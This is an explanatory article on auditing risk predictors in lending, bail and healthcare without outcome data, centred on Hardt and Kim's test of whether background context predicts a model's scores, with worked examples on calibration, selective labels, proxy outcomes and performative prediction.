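# Auditing a Predictor Without Outcomes by Testing Whether Context Predicts Its Outputs

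## What an audit of a predictor needs, and why outcomes are often missing

Lenders, courts, hospitals and schools use statistical predictors to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial at home, who gets extra medical care and which pupils get extra attention. A predictor takes a person's recorded features and returns a score, or a yes/no label, about something that has not happened yet. Auditing one usually means waiting for the outcomes and comparing them with the predictions. In *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, Hardt and Kim (2022) proposed an audit that needs no outcomes. The auditor measures how well facts about people's background predict their scores. The usefulness of this method depends on how often the usual audit fails and on what an auditor learns from it when it works.

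### The parts of an audit

Take a bank that wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. Four quantities describe the situation:

- X, the features: what the bank knows about the applicant on the day. For a US credit score this is the credit file, with amounts owed, length of credit history, recent applications for credit and so on.
- Y, the outcome: 1 if the borrower later defaults, 0 if not. US credit scores conventionally count a borrower as defaulting who falls 90 or more days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters, as Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, explain.
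- h(X), the predictor's output: either a score between 0 and 1 (0.2 means a 20% chance of default) or a plain yes/no label.
- W, the context: background facts that the auditor chooses, usually ones that were fixed before the borrower did anything, such as place of birth or parents' education. The choice is open to argument. Hardt and Kim point out that a person's own schooling, for instance, is partly the person's doing and partly society's.

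A loss function measures the error of each prediction. Squared loss is (Y − h(X))², so for a borrower with a score of 0.2, the loss is 0.04 if they repay and 0.64 if they default. Zero-one loss suits yes/no labels and counts errors, so its average over all applicants is the probability that Y ≠ h(X). The auditor wants the expected loss, which is the average over all applicants, but can only compute the average over a sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for treating the sample average as an estimate of the expected loss: the evaluation data played no part in building the model, the cases are independent draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them.

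Calibration is a narrower property than low loss. A calibrated predictor is one whose score of 0.2 really does go with a default rate of 20%. Hardt and Kim rely on a relaxed form, weak calibration, which has two requirements within each context. The average score has to equal the default rate, E[h(X)|W] = E[Y|W], and the scores also have to satisfy E[Y·h(X)|W] = E[h(X)²|W]. The latter equation rules out a predictor that gets the average right but scatters its scores around that average for no reason. (Checking either equation takes outcomes, which becomes awkward later on.)

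An auditor may also have only black-box access, which means seeing the predictor's inputs and outputs but not its code or training data. Even the buyer of a model can be in this position. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology from a vendor.

### Auditing against outcomes

The same guidance calls the usual audit "outcomes analysis", in which the bank compares the model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. The previous US guidance, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2011), also distinguished tests of whether a model ranks people correctly from tests of whether its forecasts are right in absolute terms. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

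Albanesi and Vamossy did a full audit of this sort on a widely used credit score. They had quarterly credit files from the bureau Experian for a panel of a million US households from 2004 to 2015, so for most quarters they had both the score and the borrower's behavior over the following two years. To measure ranking, they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The credit score's AUC was about 85%, against about 91% for a machine-learning model they trained on the same kind of information. The score did worse on absolute risk. Borrowers in the "subprime" band defaulted at a rate of 44%, but 22% of them behaved like the safer band above and 15% like the riskier band below. Across all bands, the score put 41% of consumers in a category that did not match their actual default risk. Albanesi and Vamossy also found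 that the score performed worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers.

That is a good outcome-based audit, and it needed twelve years of linked records. No law requires companies that sell credit scores to publish performance figures, so an outsider has to gather the scores and outcomes alone.

### How outcomes go missing

The most obvious reason outcomes are missing is that they take time to arrive. A bank that adopts a new credit model and uses the conventional definition of default will not know for two years how its first borrowers turned out. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the typical delay in consumer credit as 12 to 36 months. Card fraud comes to light within days or months. In clinical prediction, the outcome may not appear for years, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

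Delayed outcomes can also invalidate an audit that looks sound. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, describe a public benchmark that trains models on LendingClub loans from before 2016 and tests them on loans from 2016. A loan made in December 2015 was still running in January, so no real lender could have learned from its outcome in time. Keeping only finished loans makes the problem worse, because the newest loans in the training data are then the ones that ended early, through quick default or quick repayment. Many public credit datasets also include columns that were filled in after the default, such as the amount the lender recovered. A model trained on those columns will appear to perform better than any lender could in practice. Hardt and Kim found a similar problem in several credit-default datasets, which leave it unclear whether people had already defaulted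 when the features were collected. Such datasets cannot be used to show that a model predicts anything.

No statistic computed from X, W and h(X) alone can establish that a predictor is accurate, unless the auditor adds an assumption that ties scores to outcomes. This limit applies to every audit without outcomes, including Hardt and Kim's, and to monitoring things that are available at once, like the distribution of scores or of applicants' features. Solozobov tried four such monitors on 1.37 million LendingClub loans with artificial disturbances added. The monitors reacted when the features shifted but did not change at all when only the link between features and default changed, because none of them takes Y as an input. Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities, on the assumption that these are calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*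 warns that such estimates are typically too high once the link between features and outcome has changed. The OCC's 2011 advice was to use early-warning measures to complement a later check against outcomes and never to replace it, which seems right.

Waiting does not always help, because the bank will never find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Since a decision determines which cases have outcomes, those cases are not the random sample of all cases that the usual estimate of loss requires. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

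D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model would make better lending decisions than its loan officers had. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could easily check who was right from the repayment record. But if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

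We can calculate the size of the resulting uncertainty. Let p be the share of all applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have approved. Let the cost of lending to a defaulter be 1 and the cost of refusing a good borrower be c. If everyone in that group would have defaulted, the model does worse than the officers by p on these cases. If everyone would have repaid, it does better by c·p. The data therefore leave a gap of (1 + c)·p between the model's worst and best possible results, and a larger sample does not shrink it. With p at 10% and equal costs, the gap is 0.2, which would exceed most realistic differences between a model and a loan officer.

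Lenders often impute the missing outcomes of refused applicants from the outcomes of accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this method, called "reject inference", as popular in credit. It can go wrong because loan officers may have acted on things they never wrote down, such as how the applicant came across in the interview. Two applicants with identical files, one accepted and one refused, may then differ in a way that matters for repayment.

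In other cases outcomes are recorded promptly for everyone, but they measure the wrong thing. Courts want to predict crime but have data on arrests, and hospitals want to predict illness but have data on the cost of care. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how badly such a proxy can mislead. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to collect the same arrest record there, but the same policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, worsen its predictions of crime. In simulations based on this example, the model that included neighbourhood predicted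 arrests better at every setting. It predicted behaviour worse whenever the link between neighbourhood and behaviour was weak, so an auditor with only arrest data would have recommended the wrong model in those cases.

Those simulations used invented crime figures because nobody has the real ones. Health data allow something closer to a direct check. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that a commercial tool built to predict medical spending was less likely to enrol Black patients in a care programme than equally sick white patients, because unequal access to care had kept Black patients' costs down. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data from that case to train two new models to predict spending, one on 150 variables and one on 128, leaving out demographics and past costs. They counted how many enrolled patients had three or more chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model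 found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The public version of the data is synthetic, made to resemble the original records, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact counts. Proxies like spending are hard to audit because nothing in the spending data would have revealed the problem. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data alone cannot show whether a gap between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

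Finally, the prediction may itself have changed the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses Cook County, where officials for a time used a risk score to recommend which defendants should be released under supervision before trial. The score forecast who would fail to appear in court if released without any intervention. Suppose a defendant with a high score is put under supervision and appears in court. The score might have been wrong, or it might have been right and the supervision worked. The court record would be the same in either case. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call such forecasts performative predictions.

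### Accuracy and information are separate questions

Missing outcomes make it hard to check whether a predictor's outputs are accurate. People often expect the same audit to answer a different question, which is what information the outputs rest on. Hardt and Kim introduce this question with two equally accurate loan predictors, one that picks up on borrowers' conduct and another that picks up on historical associations between demographics and repayment.

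An invented example with numbers shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose borrowers fall into four equally large groups, with these default rates:

| | Has missed a payment | Has never missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Parents without a degree | 50% | 30% |
| Parents with a degree | 30% | 10% |

One predictor uses only conduct, and gives 0.4 to everyone who has missed a payment and 0.2 to everyone else. The other infers the parents' education from traces in the credit file, and gives 0.4 to borrowers whose parents have no degree and 0.2 to the rest. Both are calibrated overall, because 40% of the people they score at 0.4 default, as do 20% of those they score at 0.2. Both have an expected squared loss of 0.20. Even with complete, prompt and perfectly measured outcomes, an auditor who compared overall accuracy would rate them equally.

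Breaking the results down by parents' education distinguishes the two predictors, but the result is slightly perverse. The conduct predictor looks miscalibrated because it averages 0.3 in both groups, where the true rates are 40% and 20%, while the predictor that ignores the borrower's conduct looks perfectly calibrated.

The difference is large for the borrower because the background predictor gives someone who has never missed a payment the same score as someone who has, provided their parents had the same schooling. Hardt and Kim argue that treating such a score as an assessment of the individual is misleading, however accurate the score may be. An auditor can detect the difference without outcomes, using only the scores and the parents' education, because parents' education perfectly predicts the background predictor's scores but does not predict the other predictor's scores at all.

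Hardt and Kim's test answers this question. An auditor can't learn anything about accuracy from the test alone, since scores drawn at random would also be independent of parents' education.

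## How the test of outputs against context works

The check on parents' education in the loan example is a small case of a general method. *Backward baselines*, the first version of Hardt and Kim's paper (2022), defines two ideal types of predictor and two baselines that help an auditor judge how close a real predictor comes to either type.

### Backward and forward predictors

A predictor is backward if its outputs carry no information about the outcome once the auditor knows the context. In symbols, h(X) and Y are independent given W. The loan predictor that inferred parents' education is backward when W is parents' education. It gives the same score to all borrowers whose parents have the same education, so the score can't distinguish which of them will default.

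A predictor is forward if its outputs are independent of W. The loan predictor that used only missed payments is forward because half the borrowers in each group get 0.4 and half get 0.2.

The names reflect a time order in which W comes before X and X comes before Y. But the definitions are purely statistical, and Hardt and Kim note that their results assume no particular causal structure. For example, if an auditor uses last month's weather as W, the test will correctly measure how well that weather predicts the model's outputs.

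Most real predictors are neither purely backward nor purely forward. A predictor that assigns scores by lottery satisfies both definitions, because its scores are independent of everything.

Any rule that uses only W is backward, because it gives everyone in a context the same output. A predictor whose outputs vary within a context is also backward if that variation is unrelated to the outcome. If a bank's predictor is backward, randomly shuffling its scores among applicants with the same background would not change the expected loss. Expected loss depends only on how often each output occurs with each outcome. Within a context, the scores were already independent of the outcomes. Shuffling keeps them independent and preserves the mix of scores, so each combination of score and outcome is as common as before.

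### The two baselines and the procedure

Let g\*(W) be the best prediction of the outcome from the context W alone. Under squared loss, this is the average outcome in that context, E[Y|W], and under zero-one loss it is the more common outcome. The expected loss of g\* is the backward prediction baseline. Hardt and Kim argue that if a predictor does no better than this baseline, its user could have got the same performance by stereotyping.

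Computing that baseline requires outcomes, so Hardt and Kim define a second one that replaces the outcome with the predictor's own output. Let gʰ(W) be the best prediction of h(X) from context alone, which is the average score in the context or, if h outputs labels, the more common label. In effect, gʰ rounds each person's score to the average for their context. Its expected loss in predicting h(X) is the backward rounding baseline, which under squared loss equals the average variance of the scores within contexts. A low value means that context almost determines the output. The calculation doesn't use Y, so an auditor can do it even when outcomes are missing or the predictions have changed them.

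The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose W, and collect the pair (W, h(X)) for each person in a sample from the population that the predictor serves.
2. Split the pairs at random into a fitting set and a held-out set.
3. On the fitting set, fit a model of the output from W. With a few contexts, the average output in each one is enough. With many contexts, or several context variables at once, a regression or a set of decision trees will do.
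4. Measure the model's error on the held-out set.
5. Compare this with the error of a constant guess, meaning the overall average score or the most common label.

Under squared loss, one minus the ratio of the two errors is the share of the variance in scores that W explains. The auditor needs only black-box access to the predictor, and doesn't need the features if someone has already run it and saved the scores.

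### Four scores in two contexts

Suppose a population has two equally common contexts. In the low-risk context, half of the people have a 20% chance of the outcome and half have a 40% chance. In the high-risk context, the chances are 60% and 80%. The predictor gives each person their true chance as a score.

The average score is 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 misses by 0.3 for half of the people and by 0.1 for the other half. Its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The average scores within the two contexts are 0.3 and 0.7, and guessing each person's context average misses by 0.1 for everyone. The backward rounding baseline is therefore 0.1² = 0.01, which is 80% lower than 0.05, so W explains 80% of the variance in scores.

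An auditor who also had outcomes could compute three more errors, this time in predicting Y:

- A constant guess of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25.
- The context averages have an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the backward prediction baseline.
- The predictor itself has an error of 0.20, the average of 0.2 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2.

The predictor improves on stereotyping by 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01, which is exactly the backward rounding baseline. (A later derivation shows why.)

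This predictor gives everyone the correct probability, yet context still explains 80% of its scores. A high share may therefore only reflect how risks are distributed in the population, and doesn't prove that the model is bad.

Suppose the bank, court or school turns the scores into yes/no labels with a cutoff of 0.5. Everyone in the low-risk context gets a "no" and everyone in the high-risk context gets a "yes". The labels depend only on W, even though the scores did not. Someone with a 20% risk gets the same decision as someone with a 40% risk. An auditor should test the output that people act on, so if they see only the label, a reassuring audit of the score is irrelevant.

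### Errors in the fit

The comparison with a constant guess is needed because a model can predict outputs accurately without learning anything from context. Suppose a fraud model flags 1% of card payments in every country. A second model that predicts these flags from country will be right 99% of the time by always answering "not flagged". This is no better than a constant guess, so knowing the country doesn't improve the predictions.

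Testing on a held-out set helps avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. If 1,000 people in 200 contexts received random scores, the context averages would explain about 20% of the variance in the data used to compute them, but they would predict new people's scores less accurately than the overall average would.

Other errors make a predictor look less dependent on context than it is. A fitted model's held-out error tends to be above the true baseline, because no fitted model can beat the best possible one on average. A crude model is more likely to miss a pattern than to produce a false one. Mistakes in W usually also make the dependence look weaker. In the four-score example, if a tenth of the context records are wrong at random, the average scores in the recorded contexts become 0.34 and 0.66, and W appears to explain 51% of the variance instead of 80%. Such mistakes are common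 in audits for race, because lenders and insurers often have no record of it and auditors guess it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows, for insurance premiums, how such guesses mix the effects of the true groups.

An average over contexts can also hide a small group. Suppose 1% of applicants come from one town and all get the same bad score, while scores everywhere else have a within-context variance of 0.01. The backward rounding baseline is then 0.0099 instead of 0.01, a difference too small for an auditor to notice. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the variance for each context as well as the average.

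### Why deleting the context does not do the same job

Removing W from a predictor's features doesn't reliably keep background out, because other features often encode W. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In their example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide his sexual orientation, because his male friends' preferences help to predict it.

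Deleting the protected attribute has had mixed results in experiments. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it in four policy settings. Deletion somewhat reduced disparities in models for education crowdfunding and student outcomes, but didn't eliminate them in either. It had no effect on a model for housing safety, and it made models for inmate mental health somewhat less fair on average. Similarly, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that in language models that set interest rates for hypothetical borrowers, an indirect sign of race, such as the borrower's alma mater, activated the same layers as the explicit mention it replaced.

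Deletion also works poorly as a measurement. An auditor might train the model with and without W and treat the difference in accuracy as the contribution of background. If the other features encode W completely, deleting it may not reduce accuracy, and the auditor would measure a contribution of zero even for a purely backward predictor. Outsiders also can't retrain a vendor's model.

Lenders often look for proxies by screening features one at a time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the lender Upstart, proposes a more systematic way to do this. It flags a feature if members of a protected group are sufficiently concentrated in any range of its values, even when the feature as a whole is only weakly related to the group. Sharma fixes the strength of evidence needed to flag a range, so the percentage of people in the range who must belong to the group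 depends on how common the group is. If the percentage were instead fixed at 95%, flagging a range would require evidence 32 times as strong for a group that makes up 3% of the population as for one that makes up half.

Screening features one at a time can flag a feature that reveals someone's background but has no influence on the model, and it can miss features that reveal background only in combination. The backward rounding baseline measures the combined result, regardless of how the model produced it. But it can't identify which feature is responsible, so a lender that wants to repair its model will also need something like Sharma's screening.

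### What each baseline can rule out

An auditor who has outcomes can show that a predictor is not purely backward. Within a context, a backward predictor's output is independent of the outcome, so it amounts to a guess made from context alone, perhaps with some random variation. No such guess has a lower expected loss than g\*, so a predictor whose loss is below the backward prediction baseline must carry some information beyond context.

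A predictor whose loss only equals the baseline may still not be backward, as Hardt and Kim warned in a paragraph of their first version that they later cut. In the earlier loan example, the predictor based on parents' education sets the baseline. The predictor that uses only missed payments has the same expected loss but is purely forward.

We can reasonably expect a decent model to at least match the baseline if its features encode W, as Hardt and Kim assume throughout their first version, because the model could then reconstruct W and predict from it. But a lender whose files contain nothing that reveals family background may do worse than the baseline without having made any mistake.

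An auditor can show that a predictor is not purely forward without seeing any outcomes. A purely forward predictor's outputs have the same distribution in every context, so knowing the context doesn't help to guess them. If the model fitted on W beats a constant guess on held-out pairs by more than sampling error, the predictor is not purely forward.

Again the reverse does not hold, and the choice of loss function matters. Suppose a predictor flags 10% of people in one context and 40% in another equally common one. The best guess for any individual is "not flagged" in both, so knowing W does not improve predictions under zero-one loss, even though people in the second context are four times as likely to be flagged. Under squared loss, W does help, explaining 12% of the variance in the labels. But squared loss can miss other differences. If everyone in one context scores 0.5, and people in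 the other score 0.1 or 0.9 equally often, both averages are 0.5 and W explains none of the variance, even though a score of 0.9 identifies a person's context with certainty. Comparing the full distribution of scores in each context avoids both problems.

### From the scores to the outcomes

By itself, the test without outcomes shows only how outputs relate to context. If the predictor is weakly calibrated, the test also shows how informative the scores are about outcomes.

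The first requirement of weak calibration is E[h(X)|W] = E[Y|W], which makes gʰ and g\* the same rule. An auditor who has seen only scores, not outcomes, then has the best possible rule for predicting outcomes from context.

For yes/no labels, Hardt and Kim get the same result from a condition they call confidence, which requires the labels to match the more common outcome at least as often as the outcomes themselves do. If 70% of the borrowers in a context repay and the predictor labels at least 70% of them as repayers, then the more common label is also the more common outcome. The definition states this condition only on average, but the proof needs it to hold within every context. For example, cutting the four scores at 0.3 produces labels that match the more common outcome 75% of the time overall, compared with 70% for the outcomes, so the condition holds on average. But the labels in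 the low-risk context split evenly between "yes" and "no", so an auditor could not infer from them that "no" is the more common outcome there.

The second requirement of weak calibration, E[Y·h(X)|W] = E[h(X)²|W], explains the match between 0.01 and 0.21 − 0.20. Split the error of the context average into two parts:

Y − g\*(W) = (Y − h(X)) + (h(X) − g\*(W))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within a context, the expected value of the product is

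E[Y·h(X)|W] − E[h(X)²|W] − g\*(W)·(E[Y|W] − E[h(X)|W])

The first two terms cancel by the second requirement, and the bracket is zero by the first. The squares remain, so

E[(Y − g\*(W))²] = E[(Y − h(X))²] + E[(h(X) − g\*(W))²]

The left-hand side is the backward prediction baseline. The right-hand side is the predictor's own loss plus a term that equals the backward rounding baseline because g\* and gʰ coincide. The rounding baseline therefore equals the predictor's improvement over stereotyping. It also equals the average covariance between score and outcome within contexts, since replacing E[Y·h(X)|W] with E[h(X)²|W] turns the covariance formula into the variance of the scores.

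Without outcomes, the auditor can draw these conclusions only by assuming weak calibration. For yes/no outcomes, that assumption is strong enough to give the predictor's accuracy as well. The average scores of 0.3 and 0.7 would imply a backward prediction baseline of 0.21, and subtracting the rounding baseline of 0.01 would give the predictor's error of 0.20. The identity relies on the same assumption, so it warrants as much caution as certifying a model's accuracy this way.

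An auditor who has outcomes can avoid the assumption with another of Hardt and Kim's baselines, which resamples the outcomes. The auditor replaces each person's outcome with that of a random person from the same context, then recomputes the predictor's loss. This preserves the relation between context and outcome but breaks any link between a person's score and their own outcome. Expanding the squares shows that the loss rises by exactly twice the average covariance between score and outcome within contexts, whether or not the scores are calibrated. In the four-score example, the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.22. For a backward predictor, it doesn't change, for the same reason that shuffling the scores changes nothing.

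### How safe is the calibration assumption?

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the condition that Hardt and Kim call weak calibration. It also proved that, under this condition, the mean of the squared scores within each group can't exceed the mean of the squared true rates. Weakly calibrated scores therefore never overstate how much risk varies among people from the same background, though they may understate it.

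Training a model to minimise its loss does not always produce weak calibration, although Hardt and Kim say that it does. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a counterexample with logistic regression, one of the most common methods for predicting yes/no outcomes. Half of the cases are negative, with a feature spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with the feature spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true rate of positives is therefore 0% when the feature is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the resulting scores are badly calibrated. It could have produced a constant score of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, but that score has a higher loss.

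Błasiok and colleagues proved that a predictor is approximately calibrated if no simple adjustment of its finished scores would reduce the loss by much. They consider this condition plausible for large, well-trained neural networks, although an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Weak calibration similarly requires that a regression of outcomes on scores, run separately in each context, have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so that shifting or stretching the scores in that context could not improve them.

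The identity requires the predictor to be calibrated in each context. The loan predictor that uses missed payments is calibrated overall, but not within the groups defined by parents' education. Its backward rounding baseline is 0.01, while its improvement over the backward prediction baseline is zero, so the identity fails. More generally, a purely forward predictor can't be weakly calibrated when outcome rates differ between contexts, because its average score is the same in all of them.

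Even if a vendor shows that its scores were calibrated in each context last year, an auditor can't assume that they still are. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who knows everything about the old population and the full distribution of features in the new one still can't determine a classifier's accuracy in the new population without assumptions that fix how features relate to outcomes there.

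### What holds without any outcomes

For yes/no labels, one useful result survives without any assumption about calibration. Take a context in which the predictor gives a share p of people a "yes". Let a be the average outcome among those people and b the average outcome among the rest. The covariance between label and outcome in that context is

p(1 − p)(a − b)

If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a − b can't be larger than 1, so the covariance is at most p(1 − p). This bound holds for any outcome on that scale, including one that nobody has measured. It applies to crime as well as arrests, so an auditor worried about proxy outcomes can still rely on it.

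The bound is small when nearly everyone in a context gets the same label. If 95% of them do, the covariance is at most 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. An auditor can use the held-out squared error of any model that predicts labels from W as a cautious upper limit, even if the model fits imperfectly, because that error is, sampling error aside, at least as large as the average of p(1 − p).

However, the covariance can be well below the bound. With the cut at 0.3, half of the people in the low-risk context get a "yes", so the bound there is 0.25, but the actual covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.05. Labels can also be informative about a few people even when the bound is low. If a predictor flags 1% of the people in a context and all of them default, the covariance is below 0.01, but the flag is very useful to the lender. This is another reason to make the comparison with a constant guess, which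 helps show whether labels are predictable because they follow context or because flags are rare everywhere.

Scores have no such guarantee, because a score can vary by any amount for any reason. Within a context, the covariance between score and outcome equals the variance of the scores times the slope of the best-fit line relating outcomes to scores. The auditor can measure the variance, but can't measure the slope without outcomes. The slope is 1 if the scores are weakly calibrated, but otherwise it could be almost anything.

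Suppose the slope is 0 because the scores in the four-score population have been shuffled within each context. People in the low-risk context get 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, and people in the high-risk context get 0.6 or 0.8. The pairs of context and score look exactly as they did before the shuffle. W still explains 80% of the variance and the rounding baseline is still 0.01, but what looks like individual information is noise. No analysis of the pairs could reveal this, however large the sample.

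The slope can also be very large. If we move the original scores towards their context averages, so that 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.299 and 0.301, and 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.699 and 0.701, W explains more than 99.99% of the variance. The scores then appear to depend entirely on context, but they still rank people within each context exactly as the true rates do. A lender that accepts the quarter of applicants with the lowest scores would choose the same people as before.

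| Scores | Variance explained by W | Backward rounding baseline | Squared error in predicting outcomes | Correct ranking within contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 80% | 0.01 | 0.20 | Yes |
| True rates, shuffled within contexts | 80% | 0.01 | 0.22 | No |
| Squeezed to 0.3 or 0.7, ± 0.001 | 99.998% | 0.000001 | 0.2098 | Yes |
| Context averages only | 100% | 0 | 0.21 | No |

Squeezed scores are easier to deal with than noise. If the auditor replaces every score with its rank in the whole sample, W again explains 80% of the variance. Ranks are not probabilities, so the identity for calibrated scores doesn't apply to them, but they are better to test when the user of the scores acts on rank. Testing the final yes/no decisions also works, and the bound applies to them. Noise has no comparable remedy. An auditor who finds a lot of variation within contexts can conclude that the scores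 don't just restate background, but not that the variation means anything.

### Forward prediction and demographic parity

When W is a protected attribute such as race or sex, the definition of a forward predictor is the same as demographic parity (also called statistical parity), a fairness criterion that requires a predictor's outputs to be independent of group membership. Dwork and colleagues relaxed this criterion to let the distributions of outputs in two groups differ by at most a small amount ε. They showed that members of both groups then have nearly the same chance of any given output, and that knowing the output barely helps one guess which of two equally large groups a person belongs to. The backward rounding baseline tests the same relation in the opposite direction, by predicting outputs from groups.

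This equivalence means that objections to demographic parity also apply to forward prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that parity would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another. A model that predicted every default correctly would fail the test for pure forward prediction if default rates differed by parents' education. So it would be a mistake to require that W explain nothing.

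Passing doesn't establish much about fairness either. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that interviews the right number of minority candidates but doesn't try to pick the good ones. The firm satisfies parity, and may later cite the poor results as a reason to discriminate. They also note that parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subgroups. A score that is independent of parents' education may still depend heavily on the combination of parents' education and neighbourhood, so the finding holds only for the W that the auditor tested.

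Independence between outputs and context does not seem to establish what a person's output would have been in a different context. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's output would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Hardt and Kim cite Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that parity is basically equivalent to this requirement. Silva (2024) rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, because parity concerns the distribution of outputs in groups, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to an individual. Silva shows that for any predictor that satisfies parity but ignores counterfactual assumptions, it is easy to construct a causal story that fits all the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.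 Silva's objection seems right, so an auditor who finds that loan scores are independent of parents' education cannot conclude from this that a particular borrower would have had the same score with different parents.

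## How predictions that change outcomes mislead an audit

An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes assumes that the same outcomes would have occurred without the predictions. This assumption is safe for weather forecasts but often wrong for predictions about people. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and congest it.

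In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast that had authority. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can influence events and still come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their argument. Let R(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets after a pollster publishes a forecast of p. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for some p between 0 and 1, and a forecast of that p comes true. But this argument concerns a single public forecast, whereas a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and the bank later retrains it on the results.

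### The performative prediction framework

Statistical learning usually assumes one fixed distribution of features and outcomes, and the best model is the one with the lowest expected loss on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced the fixed distribution with a map. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a regression. Then D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once someone deploys that model. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data from its own deployment:

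PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ)

The parameter θ appears here in both the loss and the data, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that there are two ways to lower the risk. These are learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means shifting the data towards something easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that a model can have:

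- A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate model faces the data that it would itself produce.

An auditor can check stability with data from a single deployment, by fitting the best available model to those data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Checking optimality is much harder, because it depends on the data that other models would have produced if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

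### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a feature X that is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability of heads is

0.5 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the feature itself, and ε is the strength with which the coin follows the forecast. Under squared loss, the performative risk works out as

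PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

If coins ignored forecasts, the best choice would be θ = μ. On the data that a deployed model θ produces, the best-fitting parameter is μ + εθ, so a stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Minimising the performative risk gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the three models are:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual rate of heads when X = +1 | Performative risk |
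|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Suppose an auditor tests the static model before launch, on coins that have not yet responded to any forecast. The model's expected loss is 0.21. After launch, the loss falls to 0.194 because the coins have moved towards the forecasts, although the model has not changed.

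The stable model passes an outcome audit because its forecast of 75% exactly matches the observed rate. The data do not show that the rate would have been 70% without the forecast.

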